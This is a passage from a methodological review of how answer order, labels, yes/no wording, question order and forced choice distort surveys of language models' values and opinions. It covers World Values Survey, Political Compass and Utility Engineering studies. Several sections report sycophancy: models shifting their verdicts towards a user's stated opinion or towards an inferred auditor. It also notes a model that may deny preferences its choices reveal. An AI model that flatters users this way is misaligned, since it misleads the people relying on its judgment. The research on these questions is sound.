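Shen and colleagues tested the effects of answer order and labels separately on 206 World Values Survey questions. Their main set was ten models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For the order test, they reversed which label went with which answer, so that "very important" was D instead of A. For the label test, they replaced the letters with other labels, such as the numbers 0 to 3. They averaged each result over three prompts: a plain instruction, one that began the model's reply for it, and one with a solved example about which animal lives in water. Selection bias remained significant after this averaging, which is common practice.

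Larger models answered more consistently, whether the answer was read by label, by whole sequence or by generated text. Models that were more sensitive to changes in the options also tended to be more sensitive to changes in the prompt's wording. Across models, the correlation between the mismatch rates for these two kinds of change was 0.90 for the label method, 0.65 for the sequence method and 0.93 for generated text.

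The sequence method was the least affected by order and labels, which may be partly due to its arithmetic. Suppose a model assigns label A eight times the probability of label B, and each label begins a three-token answer whose other two tokens are almost certain to follow. The method takes the cube root of each sequence's probability, so the odds become 2 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. This flattening lowers the divergence between distributions, but it cannot explain a lower mismatch rate because it does not change which option is most likely.

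When Shen and colleagues varied the prompt, generated text was steadier than label probabilities in the Llama and Qwen families, but it was not consistently the safer method. They sampled ten replies to each multiple-choice prompt and extracted the chosen label from each reply, so the result is only weak evidence about open-ended evaluation. Sampling also adds variation, even when the question stays the same. If a model chooses one of two options 55% of the time, the other will get a majority in about 23% of 30-reply samples.

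Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested whether order bias has a consistent direction. They gave nine models 62 World Values Survey questions in original and altered forms, simulating more than 167,000 interviews. They expected primacy, a lean towards the first option, but found recency, a lean towards the last, in all nine models. When they reversed the list, models chose the option that had been first more often in last place. With Llama-3.1-8B, its frequency rose by over 2,000%. That percentage alone does not give the effect on a survey average, since a rise from 1% to 21% and a rise from 4% to 84% are both increases of 2,000%.

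Unlike Khan and colleagues, Rupprecht and colleagues kept each number with its answer when they reversed the list. "1 = Very important" moved to the end as a unit, so a preference for the number 1 cannot explain the result. The result is complicated, however, because the reversal also moved "Don't know" from last place to first, and the question still named the answers in their original order, which no longer matched the list. Other work has found different biases. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that order and labels dominated the survey answers of 43 models, for example through a preference for the letter A. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a new model has a recency bias and correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

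*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest mean shifts, in a small model, Phi-3-mini (3.5 billion parameters by the paper's count). The researchers studied whether the model can represent the opinions of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either told it to answer as a member of the group or used OpinionGPT, which gives the same model extra training on posts from online forums where such people answer questions. To check for order effects, they reversed the scale in a random half of the samples. After they converted the answers back to the original scale, the two orders differed by about 0.20 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, and by 0.13 to 0.30 depending on the group. In every group, the model leaned towards the options later in the list.

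This shift was far larger than some of the differences between groups. When Williams and colleagues told the model to answer as a liberal, its average was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one. As a conservative, it averaged 0.44 and 0.27. The two groups differed by at most 0.04 in either order, and reversing the scale changed which one scored higher. These averages cover many topics, so groups with similar averages may still differ on individual questions. Williams and colleagues suspect the effect was strong partly because the model is small, and they used both orders equally in their main results. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 158 American survey questions about gender and found systematic order effects in all three.

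### Results that barely moved

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found in *Stance Drift* that answer order made little difference to their main result. They gave a model a proposition, such as that fuel taxes should rise, and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that position. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. Over 112 propositions, GPT-4o-mini chose the original position 57.0% of the time. The rate was 58.4% with the options reversed and 56.9% when averaged over five random orders.

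A rate of 0.570 left plenty of room for improvement, so position bias was probably not the main cause of the errors. But the task differs from a value survey because the model has to identify someone else's position from a text written to express it. The model also seems to have given its top choices very high probability, since counting only the most probable option instead of using the full probabilities gave almost the same rate, 0.571.

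The overall rate could also hide changes that cancel out. With the options in their usual order, GPT-4o-mini recovered "agree" at a rate of 0.108 and "disagree" at 0.310. If reversing the list had swapped these two rates, the average over all five positions would have stayed the same.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also found small effects for most models. Each model gave its initial verdict on each question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers were identical in 82.7% of question-model pairs, and the first option gained only 2.1 percentage points on average. A recent model, gpt-5-mini, was a clear exception. In the study's later questions, it leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict openly, but towards the last-listed one by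 23.3 points in the yes/no format. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the type of question, even within one model.

### What separates large effects from small ones

Model size accounts for part of the difference. Rupprecht and colleagues counted how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change to the question or its options. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro often did so on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B averaged less than 5%. These figures cover all the changes they made, including misspellings. Reversing the options made answers less consistent than removing "Don't know" did, and for eight of the nine models, reversing and paraphrasing together made them least consistent. But the models that Khan and colleagues tested were among the largest of their time, and their answers still shifted considerably.

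A model's answer is also less likely to change when the model strongly prefers it. On knowledge tests, answers change easily when the top options are nearly tied, and Shen and colleagues found signs of the same pattern on value questions. When they changed the prompt, most of the models without chat training changed their answers more often than the chat-trained versions (higher mismatch rates), even though their probabilities moved less (lower divergences), because their leading options were closer together to begin with. Longer scales may create more near-ties. Rupprecht and colleagues found that nearly all models were less stable on ten-point scales than on four-point ones, which matters for the World Values Survey's ten-point moral questions.

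The size of an effect also depends on whether the researcher looks at single answers or at averages. Kamal and colleagues report that single answers were very unstable across different option orders. The most common answer to a value question made up only 0.328 of the total on average, compared with 0.485 for questions with an answer key. When they replaced the labels instead, the figures were 0.771 and 0.827. The figures for order need caution because, although they describe how they translated substituted labels back into their original meanings, for reordered lists they mention only tracking the correct answer where there was one. If they compared letters on the value questions, a model that always chose the same content would have looked unstable.

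Averaging over many questions reduces random shifts but not a consistent shift in one direction. If reversing the options shifts each answer by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.30, the average over 200 independent questions will typically shift by only 0.30 / √200 ≈ 0.02. If every answer instead moves by 0.20 in the same direction, as the average did in Phi-3-mini, the overall score also moves by 0.20, however many questions the survey contains.

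Scattered errors distort scores on Hofstede's dimensions more than a uniform shift does, because the formulas subtract one question's average from another's. If reversing the scale raises the answers to all four power distance questions by the same amount, the increases cancel out and the score does not change. Scattered errors are unlikely to offset one another across only four questions.

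## Yes/no and agree/disagree questions

Acquiescence is a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of the statement. Some language models show the reverse, a tendency to answer "no". Both are easy to confuse with position bias, since most questionnaires list "yes" before "no". Averaging over both answer orders cancels a constant bias towards the first answer but does not remove acquiescence, because a model that answers "yes" to everything does so in either order. To detect acquiescence, a researcher also has to ask about the opposite statement.

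### The reversed-statement test

Suppose that a model says yes 70% of the time to the statement that family is very important in life, and yes 60% of the time to the statement that family is not very important. The two shares should sum to 100%. They sum to 130%, an excess of 30 points. If a is the model's real agreement and the tilt adds the same amount b to both shares, then

P(yes to the statement) = a + b = 0.70,

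P(yes to its negation) = (1 − a) + b = 0.60.

Adding the two lines gives 2b = 0.30, so the tilt is 15 points and real agreement is 55%. Averaging the 70% of answers that accept the statement with the 40% that reject its negation gives the same estimate. A researcher who asked only the first question would report a clear majority, although the model is almost evenly split. If the "yes" shares for the statement and its negation sum to less than 100%, the tilt is towards "no".

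The calculation fails when one of the shares reaches 0% or 100%. With real agreement of 95% and the same tilt, the model would have to say yes to the statement 110% of the time. It can only say yes 100% of the time, and it says yes to the negation 20% of the time, so the excess shrinks to 20 points and the balanced estimate falls to 90%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which uses the same calculation, gives this as a reason to treat its own yes/no results with caution.

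Position bias can also produce an excess. If "yes" comes first in both questions, a preference for the first answer raises both shares, just as acquiescence would. A complete test therefore needs four versions, with each of the two statements shown in both answer orders.

It is hard to write two questions that are exact opposites. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) paired a question about whether it is good for American colleges to accept international students with one about whether colleges should be forbidden from accepting them. Someone who sees no benefit but opposes a ban can consistently answer no to both, so the shares answering yes to each question will sum to less than 100% even without a bias toward yes or no. "Approve" and "oppose" present a similar problem, because people who are indifferent can answer no to both.

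Adding "not" to a statement produces its exact opposite, but a model may overlook the word. A model that answers yes to a statement 70% of the time and misses the negation will also answer yes to the negated version 70% of the time. The two rates then total 140% instead of 100%, which looks like a bias toward yes. If the model accepts the original statement only 20% of the time, the same mistake gives a total of 40%, which looks like a bias toward no. Testing both statements the model usually accepts and statements it usually rejects helps to distinguish missed negations from a constant bias toward yes or no, because the constant bias keeps its direction while the effect of a missed negation reverses.

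For questions with an answer key, such as true/false tests of customs, scoring can reveal a model's bias toward one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) computes accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, and uses the lower figure. A model that always says yes gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so it scores 0%, whereas averaging the two would give 50% and hide the bias.

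### Acquiescence in people

Survey researchers have documented acquiescence for decades, in both political surveys and personality questionnaires. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites survey methodologist Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. One explanation is that respondents avoid contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire. Survey design manuals therefore recommend replacing yes/no and agree/disagree questions with a choice between two stated positions where possible. Researchers also commonly word half the items on a scale in the opposite direction, so that someone who agrees with everything scores near the middle.

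Reversed items introduce their own errors. People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, although the two amount to the same thing. Braun also notes that a negative question such as "Don't you agree?" is ambiguous, since "yes" can mean either agreement or disagreement. So even in people, part of an apparent bias toward one answer can come from how the reversed item is worded.

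### Tests on opinion and classification questions

Tjuatja and colleagues took 176 two-option opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and rewrote each as a leading question that suggested the first option. A question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now", with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". The first option had the letter A in both versions, so a constant preference for A would cancel out in the comparison. The researchers collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation.

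In six of the nine models, the leading question significantly raised the share of answers for the suggested option, by 1.9 to 18.5 points. The share fell by 11.9 points in Llama 2 13B, and two models showed no clear change. Most of the models therefore leaned towards yes, but Tjuatja and colleagues do not consider this human-like, because the models' answers also shifted after changes that do not affect people's answers. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share for the first option rose by 5.5 points with the leading question and fell by 11.7 points when the original question contained typing errors.

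Their 40 question pairs with "allow" and "forbid" are harder to interpret. The measure subtracts the share of "yes" answers to the "forbid" questions from the share of "no" answers to the "allow" questions. Three Llama 2 models without chat training scored between −42 and −60 points, the opposite of the human pattern. But "yes" was always option A, so a model that picked A every time would score −100 whatever the proposal.

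Braun avoided leading questions and tested five models on far more items, 37,975 question variants in all. The questions are about legal texts and have answer keys. They come from seven English tasks, one German and one Polish, and ask, for example, whether a contract clause is valid or void. Braun rewrote the neutral question as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and also tested "Don't you agree". The table gives the English results, with 3,394 questions for each version. The last column shows the result of applying the reversed-statement test to Braun's counts for "agree" and "disagree".

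| Model | First option, neutral question | Yes, plain yes/no | Yes, "Do you agree?" | Yes, "Do you disagree?" | Excess of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 59.0% | 67.1% | 59.0% | +26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 79.7% | 38.5% | 41.7% | 78.4% | +20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.9% | 70.7% | 75.3% | 52.7% | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 92.1% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 56.5% | −2 |

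Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The first half of the table fits this conclusion. Rewording the neutral question as a yes/no question lowered support for the first option in every model, by 15 to 41 points.

The "disagree" questions do not fit it. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option in the neutral version. Llama-3.1-8B chose that option 2,915 times, so if it were consistent it would also have answered "no" 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times, about half as often. Braun instead compares the 1,390 "no" answers with the 479 times the model chose the second option, which makes the result look like a large increase.

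Across the opposite "agree" and "disagree" questions, four of the five models said yes too often in English. In Polish all five did, by 7 to 62 points, while in German the results ranged from 15 points too few to 34 too many. Missing the negation in "disagree" could explain part of the English excess in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, which said yes to most questions of both kinds. It cannot explain the excess in Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, which said yes to fewer than half of the "agree" questions, because reading "disagree" as "agree" would then have produced too few yes answers. Braun's prompts also named "Yes" before "No", so a bias towards the first answer could also be a cause. The experiment clearly shows that yes/no wording changes answers, but it is weak evidence for a general bias towards "no".

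### Moral dilemmas

The evidence for a bias towards answering "no" is better for moral questions. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025 under a slightly different title) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with American respondents.

Cheung and colleagues had to separate two tendencies in how models answered the dilemmas. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model that answers no to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" may prefer doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias, or may simply favour the word "no". Asking "Do you stay in the meeting?" separates the two, because a model that prefers inaction will now answer yes, while one that favours "no" will still answer no. The researchers found both tendencies. The tilt towards "no"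 first appeared in their second study, which had 474 human participants for comparison, and appeared again in the third, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on the Reddit dilemmas, the difference between yes and no averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. An earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* names GPT-4o as an exception, so the tilt was not universal even among these models.

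Chat training may be the source of both biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison is informative because all three share the same pretrained model, but it covers only one model family.

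Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked what exactly attracts a model to "no". The study put twenty moral dilemmas, many of them from Cheung and colleagues' material, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. It asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it, with each answer order. The excess of "yes" then splits into two parts:

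excess with "yes" listed first = word effect + position effect,

excess with "no" listed first = word effect − position effect.

With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning answered no to nearly everything. Its shares of yes answers to "approve" and to "oppose" summed to about 9%, an excess of −0.91. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies an excess of −0.49 with "no" first. Some replies were unusable, so the direction of the excess is more certain than its exact size.

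Even this design cannot separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for denying. Huang therefore replaced the words with labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for the affirmative answer and which came first. In Sonnet 4.5 the tilt almost vanished (+0.04), so the model had favoured the word and the last position. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning switched off, showed the opposite pattern. Its excess was only −0.08 in the ordinary yes/no format, but +0.42 towards the affirmative answer with neutral labels. In the ordinary format, a bias towards affirming and a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled each other out. A model can therefore do well on the reversed-statement test and still have a large tilt when the answer words change.

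Extended reasoning reduced the large word and position effects but did not remove every bias. Sonnet 4.5's excess moved closer to zero by 0.70. Luna's ordinary excess stayed about the same at higher reasoning settings, but its preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

### When the tilt changes the answer

The tilt matters most where the model is nearly undecided, as with answer order in multiple-choice questions. Huang first measured each model's position on each dilemma with rating scales, as a number θ from −1 to 1, and then fitted the probability that it would choose a given course of action:

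P = σ((θ + m)/s) when "yes" means choosing it,

P = σ((θ − m)/s) when "no" means choosing it,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), m is the pull towards "yes", and s is larger when the answer changes more gradually with θ. The difference between the two probabilities is the excess of "yes". With m and s both at 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses the course 73% of the time in one wording and 27% in the other, an excess of 46 points. At θ = 0.8 the figures are 99% and 95%, and the excess is only 4 points.

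A small average excess can therefore mean either that the model is robust to the wording or that the questions were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no word effect even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were near its point of indecision, which is good evidence that it is robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average, but only three dilemmas were near its point of indecision, and under the fitted model it has large biases that don't show up in the other dilemmas. In an earlier study of much older models, Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of answers and found no link between uncertainty and the size of the wording effects in seven of nine models.

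Differences of this kind help explain why studies disagree. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that models leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at most 6.6 points on 240 short moral accounts before any pressure from the user. For one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Huang measured a word effect of −0.40, or 40 points towards "no". The accounts in the sycophancy study were mostly clear cases for the models, and each model had already stated its verdict in the same conversation when it was asked the yes/no question. Huang used contested dilemmas and new conversations. A value survey that asks each question once, in a new conversation, is closer to Huang's set-up.

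The small excess of "no" answers also grew when a user objected. A statement such as "I'm certain this was wrong" shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 26.4 points towards "no". Of the 90 combinations of ten models and nine kinds of user comment, 37 produced a clear shift towards "no" and 9 towards "yes". Mentioning the interviewer's opinion in a questionnaire could therefore change a model's bias towards "yes" or "no" as well as its stated view.

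Some results show a bias towards "yes" and others a bias towards "no". Chat models of 2024 and 2025 mostly leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also reports a consistent negative bias in a comparison of binary and continuous answers that included value statements. Leading opinion questions, however, moved most of the older models towards "yes", and Claude Sonnet 5 has a positive word effect even in Huang's dilemmas. Researchers cannot safely apply one model's correction to another, so each model needs its own reversed statements.

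### Answer order in the yes/no format

The position effects Huang found also vary in direction. Both Gemini models leaned towards the first answer in the ordinary yes/no format, while every sizeable effect among the Claude models favoured the last answer.

The order audit in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found less of this in most models. For 60 moral accounts per model, the researchers reversed the options in the opening question, kept the model's stated verdict the same, and repeated the user's comment. Only 5 of 60 comparisons showed a clear difference in the comment's effect, and no difference exceeded 8.5 points. Order within the final question mattered in 20 of 90 comparisons, most of them involving gpt-5-mini. That model leaned in opposite directions under yes/no and in open restatement, and it favoured the last-listed verdict by 12.9 points in lettered choices. The letter assigned to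 each verdict made no difference. A researcher who measured gpt-5-mini's position bias in one format and subtracted it from results in another could have increased the error.

### The order of successive questions

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones, and in people this effect can be considerable. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When the Clinton question came first, 50% called him honest and 60% then said the same of Gore. When the Gore question came first, 68% called him honest and 57% then said the same of Clinton. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

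Despite these shifts, the share of respondents who gave different answers about the two politicians was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%, and researchers have found similar agreement across 72 datasets. Kang tested whether this pattern also holds for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions, most of them from historical opinion surveys. Kang kept the model's first answer in the conversation when asking the second question.

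The regularity failed on 13 of the 18 pairs. On 14 pairs, reversing the order changed the two answers' probabilities by more than 30 points in total, compared with 15 points in the Clinton and Gore poll. But on 17 pairs the model put nearly all its probability on one answer in most steps, so reversing the order tended to flip the answer completely instead of shifting some of the probability. Swapping the labels A and B also changed whether the regularity held on 4 of the 13 pairs that used them. Kang concludes that researchers cannot use such probabilities to represent the spread of opinion in a population unless they first check that the probabilities vary enough. The test covers one small model, so it is weak evidence of how large order effects are in other models.

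Larger differences between models appear in personality questionnaires. *CAPE* (2025) kept earlier answers in the conversation and compared three item orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits in a fixed sequence. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, as human profiles do, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed markedly, especially when items were grouped. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), whose questions include whether most politicians are honest, found that the influence of earlier answers varies with the model, the release after further training, and the system prompt.

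*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found order effects in a survey experiment on affordable housing. In all four open models, a main estimate changed depending on whether questions about nearby or distant housing came first. The human data showed no clear change, but the study did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive to question order than people were.

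Asking each question in a new conversation removes the influence of earlier answers, and many value surveys of models already do this. The model then has no earlier answers to stay consistent with, whereas the people whose average answers it is compared with completed a whole questionnaire in sequence.

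## Forced choice, neutral options and refusals

A forced choice is a question or instruction that rules out neutral, mixed or refused answers. Researchers force a choice by using a scale without a midpoint, such as the four degrees of agreement in the Political Compass Test, or by telling the model that it must pick one option. With the scale alone, a model can still reply that it has no opinion, so many researchers add the instruction. Reading the answer from the probabilities of the option labels also forces a choice, because it ignores anything else the model might reply.

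Researchers who do not force a choice must decide how to score replies that pick no option. If they exclude these replies, the result may depend on the few questions the model answered. If they count them as neutral, they treat a refusal to discuss abortion, for example, as a middle position on it.

### The Political Compass experiments

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested how much language models' results on the Political Compass Test depend on forcing the models to choose one of the given answers. They found twelve earlier works that had given language models this test, ten of which forced a choice. Some presented this as a way to bring out a model's true leanings.

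The researchers gave the 62 propositions to ten chat models, with the four options but no instruction to pick one. They counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one option. They then tried four forcing instructions. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would also die.

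| Model | Valid answers without forcing, out of 62 | Effect of the forcing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0 and 0 | Few or no valid answers under any instruction |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0 and 1 | At least 80.6% valid under every instruction |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | Most valid answers under the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 4 to 28 | Complied with the plain instructions but not with the threats |
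| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 47 | 100% valid under every instruction |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 44 | Most valid answers under the mildest instruction |

Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the invalid replies by hand and found only 6 refusals to answer. A disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion appeared in 95, but 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. A neutral option would have captured some of these replies, but not the ones that argued for one side despite the disclaimer.

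Small changes in wording also moved the results. Röttger and colleagues took the two models that gave the most valid answers, Mistral 7B version 0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5, kept the threat about the lost job, and worded the opening question in ten equivalent ways. When they asked how Mistral "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 (further left) and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5 (less libertarian). For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. Depending on the wording, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

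In the last experiment, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post expressing an opinion on the proposition. They still forced a choice by telling the model to take a clear stance for or against. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched the human labels on 199 of 200 texts.

Multiple-choice and free-text prompts often gave opposite results. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them under most free-text prompts, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

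Random errors in the two formats should have produced some reversals in the other direction, so the models may have tended to agree in multiple choice, to disagree in free text, or both. The options started with "strongly disagree", so a preference for the first option cannot explain the extra agreement, though a preference for later ones could. Of the 200 texts the researchers labelled by hand, 158 expressed disagreement with the proposition. Negated propositions would help separate these explanations. One of the twelve earlier works had used some, and GPT-3.5 scored much closer to the centre on them than on the originals.

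Röttger and colleagues also report that free text made both models' answers more right-wing and more libertarian. Across both models, their percentages are consistent with 11 of 16 reversals on economic propositions moving right and 20 of 26 on social propositions moving in a libertarian direction. This is weak evidence of a change in political outlook. The models had leaned left in multiple choice, so the economic propositions they agreed with were probably mostly left-wing. If they disagreed more often in free text, their answers would shift to the right whatever the propositions were about.

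The free-text answers were unstable too. Depending on the prompt, Mistral took opposite sides on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. These figures are lower than the 14 and 23 in the multiple-choice format, but the researchers point out that a general tendency to disagree could explain the difference.

### Neutral answers in later models

These ten models are now obsolete, but researchers have examined parts of the problem on newer ones and have kept using the forced format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* collected more than 260 million forced answers to the test from seven open models. It cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues that again found different results in closed and open formats.

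In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should come first, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. The models gave one of these two neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. This suggests that in at least some newer models, a forced choice replaces a neutral answer about half the time or more. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, so a high rate of neutral answers does not show that a model lacks priorities in a particular case.

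The same researchers then had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas and ranked 16 values by how often each won. They compared this ranking with the one from the abstract questions, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when they forced a choice in both tests. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. The model's unforced abstract preferences thus predicted its choices in the dilemmas much better than its forced ones did.

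When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell close to zero or below it for many models. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of choices that remained. A neutral option can therefore improve one ranking while leaving too little data for another.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that forced choices may explain the left-wing lean that many studies have found in chatbots. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The version without chat training often completed them as a partisan would, while the chat-trained version gave a balanced overview of every political topic. According to Tam, a forced test cannot distinguish a model that favours left-wing policies from one whose default choices happen to match them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*,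 made the same model and others choose between American policies. The model fell within a tight cluster, which they considered consistent with earlier reports of a left-wing lean.

The lean does not seem to come from a general tendency to agree. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which tested six leading models in April 2026, reports that the Political Compass Test has an uneven mix of propositions, so a respondent with a mild tendency to agree would score slightly right of centre, by about 0.26 points on the paper's normalised scale. The models still scored strongly left. The paper also argues that such tests partly measure how a model adapts to the person it takes to be asking, but acknowledges that it has no fully neutral condition for comparison. The lean is therefore consistent, but its size in a forced test may not carry over to other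 situations.

### Choosing between lives in different countries

The most prominent dispute over forced choice concerns whether language models value people's lives differently depending on their country. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply only with "A" or "B". They presented each pair to the model 20 times, ten times in each order.

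They call a model's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. To test for coherence, they gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

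P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in 84% of cases. If a single set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, the choices follow a common order.

In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities for GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of the held-back preferences, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that picked "A" or "B" at random. The fit improved as models became more capable. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these are more than opinions repeated from the training data.

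To compare lives, they fitted a curve for each country, where N is the number of people:

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b.

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan had roughly the same utility as ten in the United States. Pakistani lives ranked above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

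A mild preference can produce a ratio of ten to one. If two countries have the same slope a, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. A ratio of 10 therefore means that b₁ − b₂ equals 2.3 × a, which is also the increase in utility when the number of lives rises tenfold. If a is 0.2, so that the model responds only weakly to numbers, the difference between the countries is 0.46. With both variances at 0.5, the model would then choose the first country in 68% of comparisons between equal numbers of people. The large ratio comes mostly from the model's weak response to the number of lives.

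Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking of countries depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, with each pair in both directions and three trials. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time, and every country scored 0.50. On a four-point scale without a middle, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how the question is asked, and warn against treating them as built-in biases.

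The re-test covers one model, whose ranking disappears when a neutral answer is available. It does not test the ten-to-one ratio, because it averages ratings instead of calculating how many lives the model would trade.

The two results are also compatible. Suppose a model leans towards one country by an average of 0.1 on some internal scale, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between replies, and gives the neutral answer whenever the lean is below 0.3. It will answer neutrally practically every time if that option is available, but will choose the same country in about 98% of comparisons if it has to pick one. The forced choices are almost unanimous because the lean, though small, is steady. The percentage of forced choices that favour one country therefore shows the size of the model's preference only relative to the variation in its replies.

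The conference version of *Utility Engineering* discusses how a model might express indifference when it has to choose, though it does not cite Khan and colleagues. Some models always picked the same letter in close comparisons. GPT-4o, for example, chose "A" whether a car or $3,000 came first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice changed with the amount. Mazeika and colleagues regard the fixed letter as a strategy for expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and doing so improved the fit of the utilities across many models.

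This partly answers Khan and colleagues. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries and had picked a fixed or random letter, neither study would have found a clear ranking, because both averaged over the two option orders. The lack of a neutral option alone therefore does not explain why some countries ranked above others.

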